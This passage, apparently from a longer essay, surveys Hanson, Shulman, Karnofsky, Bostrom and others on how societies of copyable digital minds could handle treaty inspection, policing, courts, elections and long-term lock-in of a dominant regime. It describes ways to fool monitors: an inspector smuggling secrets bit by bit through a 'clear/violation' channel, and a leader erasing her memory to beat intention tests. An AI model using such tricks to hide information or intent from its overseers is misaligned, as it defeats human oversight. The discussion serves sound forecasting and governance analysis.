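Shulman proposes joint inspection teams that include copies from both states' ruling lineages. He would regularly reset the inspectors and limit them to short, public messages. The teams run inside an open-source program that both states can read and that protects the inspectors from tampering. All the inspectors can check the sensory feeds, which makes it harder for the host to show them a false picture of a laboratory. Each also has an independent way to warn the outside world, so one state's copies can't stop the other's from reporting a violation.

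If inspectors were reset after their work, a state could let them into its most secret buildings without much fear that a rival would use what they learned to plan an attack. Shulman makes an exception for using their findings to punish a violation. He imagines the teams testing every citizen in the world for violations, which would be unthinkable if the inspectors could keep what they learned.

Short messages limit leaks but do not prevent them all. If a team sends one bit a day, "clear" or "violation", South's inspector could in principle send 365 bits in a year, enough for about 45 letters. Resets would not necessarily stop her, because she could follow a rule she had learned before her operators saved her, such as sending the first bit of a password on the first day and the second on the next. But each false "violation" would cause a crisis and invite other inspectors to look, so she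 could hardly send many. She would be safer using the trick to send one urgent fact.

Resets also weaken inspections. A laboratory might move one machine a week, so that each visit looks innocent and only comparing visits would reveal the new weapon. Inspectors who can't remember earlier visits would need sealed records inside the program, and those records would contain the secrets that the resets were supposed to erase.

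Bostrom is unsure whether monitoring would become easier. Digital minds could design a weapon while leaving hardly any physical trace, and encryption could hide the rest. He also describes how a leader could cheat a lie detector. She orders her subordinates to build the weapon and hide it even from her, then erases her memory of the order. When inspectors question her, she believes her own denial. An emulated leader could erase the memory just by reverting to a copy of herself saved before she gave the order.

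He suggests that states could commit themselves to testing key officials regularly for any intention to evade present or future treaties. Frequent enough tests would catch the leader after she formed the plan and before she forgot it. At 1,000 times human speed, she would have a subjective hour to do both in less than four seconds of real time. The commitment would also have to begin before anyone had made such arrangements, because a leader who had already forgotten her plan would have nothing to confess.

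Discovering a violation may not be enough either if the cheat is already too strong to punish. Bostrom considers an independent agency that could enforce the treaty even against its signatories, who would all oversee its design. To protect the vital interests of rival states, the agency would in effect have to be what he calls a singleton, a single power at the top of the world order. Shulman expects that adding more lineages to the joint teams would lead to the same result. Such a power would start with inspectors already in every building, though how long it could last is a separate question.

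### Why central rulers might be stronger

Hanson's third reason to expect strong central rulers, after speed and the use of spurs in positions of trust, is that they could use safes to reassure wary citizens.

He expects popular speeds to cluster, with each cluster about eight times faster than the one below. If most people run at 1,000 times human speed and the ruler runs at 8,000, the ruler has eight hours to think for every hour they experience. This costs eight times as much, which a state can easily afford. The ruler can read more reports and manage more ministers directly, and so depends less on layers of officials who might be misleading.

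But he would also age eight times faster than his subjects. A useful career of a subjective century would take him less than five calendar days, during which his subjects would experience only about 12 and a half years. He could slow down between crises, since emulations can change speed temporarily. He could also have spurs of himself read at high speed and give him their conclusions.

A ruler could also use a spur, a short-lived copy, to check on his officials. The spur could spend a day reading his police chief's private papers and report only whether the chief is plotting against him. The chief might agree to this more readily than to a search by a rival who would go on remembering every embarrassing detail.

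The third reason is about consent, since a ruler who asks for emergency powers today can only ask people to trust him. In *Bits Of Secrets*, Hanson suggests that a politician could prove his good intentions by letting a jury of voters review recordings of everything he has done for several months. Copies of the jurors would watch the recordings inside a safe, and the public would learn only whether they believed him. Honest rulers could then keep more secrets without losing support, which would make central rule easier for them.

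A dishonest ruler might also pass. Hanson notes that safes would make self-deception easier, because people could act on facts that aren't stored in their own heads. A ruler might have a spur negotiate with the torturers and never learn the details. The jurors would find no evidence of this unless they saw the spur's recordings as well as his. The reassurance therefore depends on a complete record of his copies, which his own officials would probably keep.

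In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, Hanson worries more about where emulations would live than about mind-reading. Most would live in one or a few big cities, which he thinks makes a world government more feasible and more likely.

### Officials who remember no one

A clerk who is reset between visits won't remember a resident who applies for a permit every week, though the resident may know the clerk well. The clerk therefore has no favours to return or grudges to settle. But she also can't learn over repeated visits that the resident always tells the truth, or remember that the resident's husband has just died.

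The resident's one advantage is that she can practise. If each new plea has a 2 per cent chance of persuading the clerk to bend the rules, she has a 64 per cent chance of finding one that works by trying a different plea on each of 50 visits. She can then use it every week and sell it to her neighbours. The state can prevent this by giving the clerk a file on every earlier visit, but the resident then has to deal with a government that keeps permanent records, even though its officials are reset.

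### Courts that can question the past

Suppose a court uses archived copies, as Hanson expects, to check what a trader knew. She swears she did not know that a shipment contained weapons. The court starts a copy of her from the last checkpoint before she signed for the shipment and asks what is in it. This copy has never heard of the trial. She may still lie if she guesses why the court is asking, but the court can question many copies under different pretexts, as loyalty testers do.

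If the court instead lets the copies live through the moment of signing again, the result is harder to interpret. If 90 out of 100 read the label and sign anyway, that shows what she tends to do, but on the day she may have been one of the ten who never read it. Even checkpoints five minutes apart can miss an intention she formed and acted on in between.

Questioning an archived copy of the trader in effect makes her testify against herself, which many legal systems do not require of a defendant. A court could send a spur into a safe with the archived copy and let out only the answer to one question, such as whether she knew about the weapons. The court would also need proof that nobody had edited her memories, since a government that held the archives could add false memories of a crime. Her clan could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each checkpoint on the day it was saved, a short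 code that would no longer match the file if anybody changed it.

### Voters who can copy themselves

Elections rely on the assumption that nobody can create an adult voter in an afternoon. Suppose one clan has 100,000 of a city's million voters and everyone else opposes it. The clan needs just over 800,000 more votes to win. It could run that many extra copies for an hour for about 8 million, less than the cost of five of the 20-year training programmes that produce templates.

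If votes were weighted by speed, as Hanson proposes, the clan could still rent more hardware for election day. To prevent that, the city could count each voter's average speed over the previous subjective year. The extra votes would then cost about 70 billion, but officials would have to monitor everybody's speed all year instead of for one hour.

Speed-weighted votes would still favour the wealthy, since anyone who can afford to run faster gets more votes. Hanson also lists random juries of voters as an institution that emulations might try. A small jury could study an issue properly, but the city would have to draw it by clan or by hardware. If it drew individual names, a clan with ten times as many copies would get ten times as many seats.

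Copies who work as officials are the hardest case for voting rights. If the ruler employs one watcher for every resident and both run at the same speed, the watchers have half the votes. They all come from templates that he chose for their loyalty, so he needs only one vote from the residents to win. A liberal constitution would have to deny the police the vote, even though the state would rely on them to enforce the result.

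## Whether a regime of resettable minds could outlast its rivals

A ruler whose copies run the police, the courts and the elections has little to fear from the people he governs, but his neighbours may still threaten him. In 2021, after Karnofsky published two essays in July, he and Hanson argued about how much this matters.

### Resetting a whole society

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky imagines a community of digital people (his term for minds such as emulations) living in a virtual environment. Its government turns authoritarian and repeals their basic rights. The head of government then reprograms the environment so that certain things, such as who is in power, can never change. If one of them is about to change, the software prevents the change or resets everyone and their surroundings to an earlier state.

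An outsider could still hack or destroy the server. But after a long period of space settlement, the server might be light-years from anyone who wanted to. Karnofsky finds the idea disturbing, although he adds that people could use the same method to prevent any dictator from gaining power.

A community that restarts from the same state with the same inputs will head for the same revolution, so the operator has to change something as well as reset it, for instance by removing the preacher who founded the new religion. The operator also has to define "about to change" so that the software reacts in time but does not restart everyone whenever a few people complain.

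Suppose the state religion would take 200 subjective years, on average, to lose its hold. At 1,000 times human speed, that is 73 calendar days. An economy that doubles every month grows more than fivefold in that time, so if the community does real work, its members wake up after each reset in a much larger economy than the one they remember.

### Who would do the work?

In his reply, *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, Hanson says Karnofsky treats the virtual world as an afterlife, where nothing people do helps to keep the servers running. In Hanson's scenario, emulations write the code, build the computers and supply them with energy and cooling, and most of them have to work most of the time to survive. If a ruler erased them all and restored copies from generations ago, he would have workers trained for jobs that no longer existed. Hanson calls this "crazy expensive". He concedes that somebody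 might pay for it, but he knows of no billionaire today who pays people to live on his island and act out a fantasy, even on a tiny scale.

The output lost to a reset depends on how long people take to relearn their jobs. Suppose a ruler restores everyone from copies saved a month earlier. The copies have missed about 83 subjective years, and they need five subjective years of training before they can work again. That training takes less than two calendar days, so the economy loses about 6 per cent of a month's growth. A ruler could accept that loss once a year. But nobody would remember how the newest machines worked, so everyone would have to learn from manuals. A rival running at the same speed would have five subjective years to attack a state whose soldiers did not know how to use their weapons. For a regime with neighbours, this seems a greater danger than the lost output.

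Ordinary repression also burdens a state. Hanson argues that governments fall when people who hold enough of the local military power coordinate a rebellion, so a totalitarian ruler has to stop them from telling each other that they are willing. The ruler must plant spies and control schools and news, and must watch and control the officials who run the system even more closely. If he allows contact with other states, his subjects may escape, plot with outsiders or learn that people elsewhere live better. Hanson expects states that avoid these burdens to win, as he thinks they often have in the past. He would expect a ruler to be able to impose changes that hardly affect anyone's work, such as the colour of the virtual wallpaper, without losing to rivals.

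Hanson makes exceptions for a world government, which has no outside competitors, and for a ruler who can largely ignore competitors because the ruler's territory is far cheaper to defend than to attack. Either could keep paying "crazy costs" to stay in control, and Hanson says he worries about such cases.

### Which kinds of control are cheap?

Karnofsky replied in the comments on Overcoming Bias that some things might be locked in with little competitive disadvantage and still be terrible for the people living with them. Modern regimes have differed widely in ideology and in respect for human rights while remaining economically and militarily competitive with each other. He also thought that several weaker conditions could together be enough. Defence would only need to be easy enough that rivals preferred to settle empty parts of space, rather than overwhelmingly easier than attack.

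His point seems right for some aims and wrong for others. A ruler who bars one clan from high office loses only what its members would have contributed in those posts. If he bans all unsupervised conversation, he loses far more, because people also use conversation to solve problems at work. So a ruler may be able to stay in power without losing much, but he would lose a lot by trying to control what everybody thinks.

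Hanson replied that Karnofsky still had to show that a world government or a strong defensive advantage was likely. If lock-in depended on one of those, he argued, it had little to do with whether people were digital. Karnofsky disagreed, saying he would worry much more under those conditions about a society that could reset its members than about one with today's technology. He described the full reset as an extreme case and suggested a version that would lose less, in which the operator resets all the minds but keeps selected information, such as research results. That would preserve designs and data, but not the skill of the people who had worked with them.

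Hanson seems to be asking how likely a regime is to be free of rivals, and Karnofsky seems to be asking how long it would last if it were. To take invented numbers, say a world government has a 10 per cent chance of forming and, if it forms, a 1 per cent chance of lasting a million years with human officials or a 50 per cent chance with resettable ones. Resets then raise the overall chance of a million-year regime from 0.1 per cent to 5 per cent. However well they work, they cannot raise it above 10 per cent, because a world government has to form first, and Hanson wants Karnofsky to justify the chance of that happening.

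In a later essay, *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky gives competition more weight. He writes that no ruler has managed to keep a society fixed because rulers die, new generations replace old ones, no government can watch everything, and droughts or shortages upset governments' plans. Many governments also want to improve things rather than preserve them. He thinks technology could greatly weaken all of these obstacles, but does not expect it to do the same to competition between societies.

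Competition might still end, he suggests, in one of three ways:

- The first state to automate scientific research could gain the equivalent of a lead of several centuries within months.
- The major powers could divide up the galaxy and commit themselves never to enter each other's territory.
- Settlements in space could turn out to be easier to defend than to attack.

He says he is far from confident in this reasoning.

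### How fast a slower regime falls behind

Suppose a rival doubles its economy every month, while the regime's spies and resets make it grow 5 per cent more slowly. After *t* months, the rival has doubled *t* times and the regime 0.95*t* times. If they started out equal, the rival is now larger by a factor of

2^(0.05*t*).

After five years, or 60 months, this comes to 2³ = 8. Other penalties give very different results:

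| How much more slowly the regime grows | Rival's lead after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 5% | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 8 times |
| 20% | 5.3 times | 28 times | 4,096 times |
| 50% | 64 times | 4,096 times | 1 billion times |

One watcher for every 20 residents takes about 5 per cent of the hardware away from productive work, and one for every resident takes 50 per cent. If growth depends on how much of the hardware does productive work, a regime that watches everybody all the time would within a year be too far behind its rivals to compete.

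With a 5 per cent penalty, the regime's prospects are much better. Sixty doublings would multiply the rival's economy by more than a billion billion, which is impossible on one planet, so growth would have to slow down long before that. Over the year or two that Hanson guesses the era would last, the rival's economy would become only 1.5 to 2.3 times as large as the regime's. Small states have survived beside far larger ones. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi puts North Korea's output at about a twentieth of South Korea's but thinks it has far more than a twentieth of the influence, because it has nuclear weapons and could shell Seoul.

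The gap between the regime and its rival stops widening once both run out of resources for growth. The regime's army then stays permanently smaller, which may not matter if defence is easier than attack. Competition therefore threatens the regime most while economies are still growing quickly.

Even a regime that loses this race could last a very long time for the people inside it. At 1,000 times human speed, five calendar years are 5,000 subjective years, about as long as people have kept written records.

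Shulman would expect the regime to grow faster than its rivals if its members were devoted enough to accept deletion. The table would then show how far free societies fell behind. He adds that a nation with a large enough lead might be able to disarm the others.

Hanson and Shulman reach opposite results partly because they consider different regimes. Hanson's ruler has unwilling subjects and has to pay for spies. Shulman's superorganism consists of willing copies and needs few spies, though it may innovate less. A ruler who governed ordinary emulations through loyal copies would combine the two, so whether his regime grew faster or slower than its rivals might depend on how many loyal copies and how many ordinary emulations it had.

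### A war that kills 90 per cent

Shulman also thinks that a society of superorganisms would be more willing to risk enormous losses in war. In his example, two powers have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. Self-concerned emulations would each face a 90 per cent chance of death if they attacked. Shulman argues that for a superorganism the losses would be no worse than the ordinary deletion and replacement of copies, because it could build new hardware with the spoils of war and quickly replace the dead.

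An operator who deletes a short-lived copy keeps the hardware the copy ran on, while a weapon that kills 90 per cent of all emulations would probably destroy most of their computers. If a tenth of the economy survives and doubles every month, it would regain its former size in about 3.3 months, or some 275 subjective years. The victors would also gain little if the attack had destroyed everything of value.

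If there are only two powers in the world, a patient superorganism might accept that delay in exchange for having no rivals afterwards. Indifference to casualties is less useful if there are three equal powers and one stays out of the war, because the attacker ends up with a tenth of the neutral power's strength.

Self-concerned emulations might also be braver than the example implies. Storing a mind costs so little that each could keep an archived copy far from any target. Those who regard a restored copy as themselves would risk losing some recent memories and a few months of calendar time. A superorganism wants its shared aims to succeed, so an enemy able to destroy every copy of its templates could still deter it.

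A reputation for ignoring casualties could win a state concessions without a fight, but it could also provoke an attack. Suppose South consists of copies who ignore casualties and North does not. Suppose also that, if South is going to attack, North's people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving if they strike first and none if they wait. North knows that the threat of retaliation will not restrain South, so if it expects an attack, it has a reason to strike first.

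In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson agrees that coordination can bring huge gains in war but doubts that it requires shared values. Human armies have kept fighting after terrible losses under conscription and military law, though few soldiers shared all their generals' aims.

One commenter on Overcoming Bias sees war as the only hope of ending server owners' rule over the emulations they host, and asks whether the strongest owners might be fairly liberal, since emulations that are free to be creative might design better weapons. That is possible, but an owner could give this freedom only to his weapons designers.

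### A regime with no rivals

The growth penalty is irrelevant to a world government because it has no rivals to overtake it. If it grows at half the possible speed, it takes 20 months instead of 10 to double ten times. It could assign a watcher to every resident and tolerate a few days of confusion after each reset.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a "dominant institution", one with uncontested economic and military power, could survive for at least millions of years. It would have to want to stay dominant and be able to produce any number of reliably loyal agents. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They claim that such an institution is feasible, for example if a large majority of the world's powers agreed to set it up, but not that anyone is likely to build it.

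They ask whether the causes that brought down past governments would still apply. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other states defeated it, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Coups have often succeeded because soldiers joined them or stood aside, which loyal agents would not do. The rest of the population would be too weak to win without their help.

The evidence on ageing rulers is mixed. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Finnveden and his co-authors mention a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, an immortal ruler with human guards gains very little, and most of the extra stability would have to come from the guards. Hanson doubts that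 emulation would end successions, because even an immortal emulation eventually becomes too inflexible for the job.

The institution would also have to survive natural disasters. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an estimate that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of wiping out humanity or permanently ending civilisation. At that rate, the risk accumulates to 63 per cent over a million years. A digital society could lower this risk by storing copies of everything in many places and using power sources that do not need sunlight, because the worst asteroid impacts and eruptions do most of their damage by darkening the sky.

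The institution might need to prevent only weapons of mass destruction, the rise of an equally strong competitor, and unauthorised departures into space. Finnveden and his co-authors think it could watch everyone with a small fraction of its output, because they expect AI systems to far outnumber humans. But in a society of emulations, one watcher for every resident would take half of the hardware.

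The institution would not have to be stable from the start either. It could make itself secure for a few decades and use that time to prepare for the next few centuries. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a new world government has a 2 per cent chance of falling each year. If the risk stays the same, the government has a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century and practically no chance of lasting a thousand years. If it halves the risk every ten years, it has a 67 per cent chance of never falling. But if the annual risk can't go below 1 in 10,000, because of dangers nobody has thought of, it will almost certainly fall within 100,000 years.

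MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) also argues that early choices can have permanent effects, against the common objection that the effects of our actions "wash out" over long enough periods. Forethought's summary of the paper, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power and widespread space settlement among the developments that could make such effects last. MacAskill thinks they are fairly likely to become possible within our lifetimes, but is "not very confident" that they will happen.

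One or other of Hanson's two exceptions may be more likely than either seems alone. Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong defensive advantage could each stop competition from deciding the future. Suppose a world government has a 40 per cent chance, strong coordination has a 40 per cent chance if there is no world government, and a strong defensive advantage has a 40 per cent chance if there is neither. The chance that all three are missing is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. On these invented figures, competition would probably stop deciding the future at some point, though a society could use that freedom for many things besides tyranny.

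Assadi also points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that a world government might break up. Even if it lasted a million years, that would be only a tiny part of the time in which the Earth can support life.

### The price of never changing

Finnveden and his co-authors consider their arguments about storing values and surviving attacks solid, but they are less certain about preventing drift. They are especially confident about stability over millions of years on Earth only because an institution could accept complete stagnation and, if dominant, impose it on everyone else. Values that make no sense on reflection could then survive because nobody would be allowed to reflect on them.

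Stagnation would also remove most of Hanson's objection to resetting a whole society. If jobs never change, copies from generations ago can still do them, so the society loses very little by resetting. Restoring the old copies would in turn help keep the society from changing.

A regime with a growing rival can't use this method. If it stops growing, a rival a thousandth of its size that doubles every month will catch up in ten months. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions that Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A regime would therefore have to defeat or absorb all its rivals before it stopped developing, and then keep any group from ever escaping to start again elsewhere.

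The regime could also ban new technology too early to save itself. Scientists expect the ageing sun to kill all complex life on Earth in one to two billion years. Emulations might survive longer, but the sun will probably consume the planet in seven or eight billion years. To last the tens of billions of years that Karnofsky has in mind, the regime would need to develop space travel before the ban.

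A regime of resettable minds might meet a rival in space that it could not control. Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and his co-authors agree that alien civilisations are the most likely exception to their argument. Barring that exception, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

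Some people might want such stability for purposes that aren't tyrannical, such as guaranteeing basic rights or banning certain weapons permanently. Hanson is wary of this too, warning that a central power strong enough to limit competition might itself fix a society's values, probably much sooner than competition would.

But competition could also lead to a fixed and unpleasant result. Karnofsky suggests that if societies keep threatening each other, the hardest-working and most aggressive minds may fill most of the galaxy and do little except pursue resources. He thinks people might have to act deliberately to keep the future open, by preventing both lock-in and unlimited competition.

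Assadi gives early farming as an example of how competition can make life worse. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Similarly, a state might outgrow a tyranny of resettable minds because it gets more work out of its own copies, and those copies might be no better off than the tyrant's.
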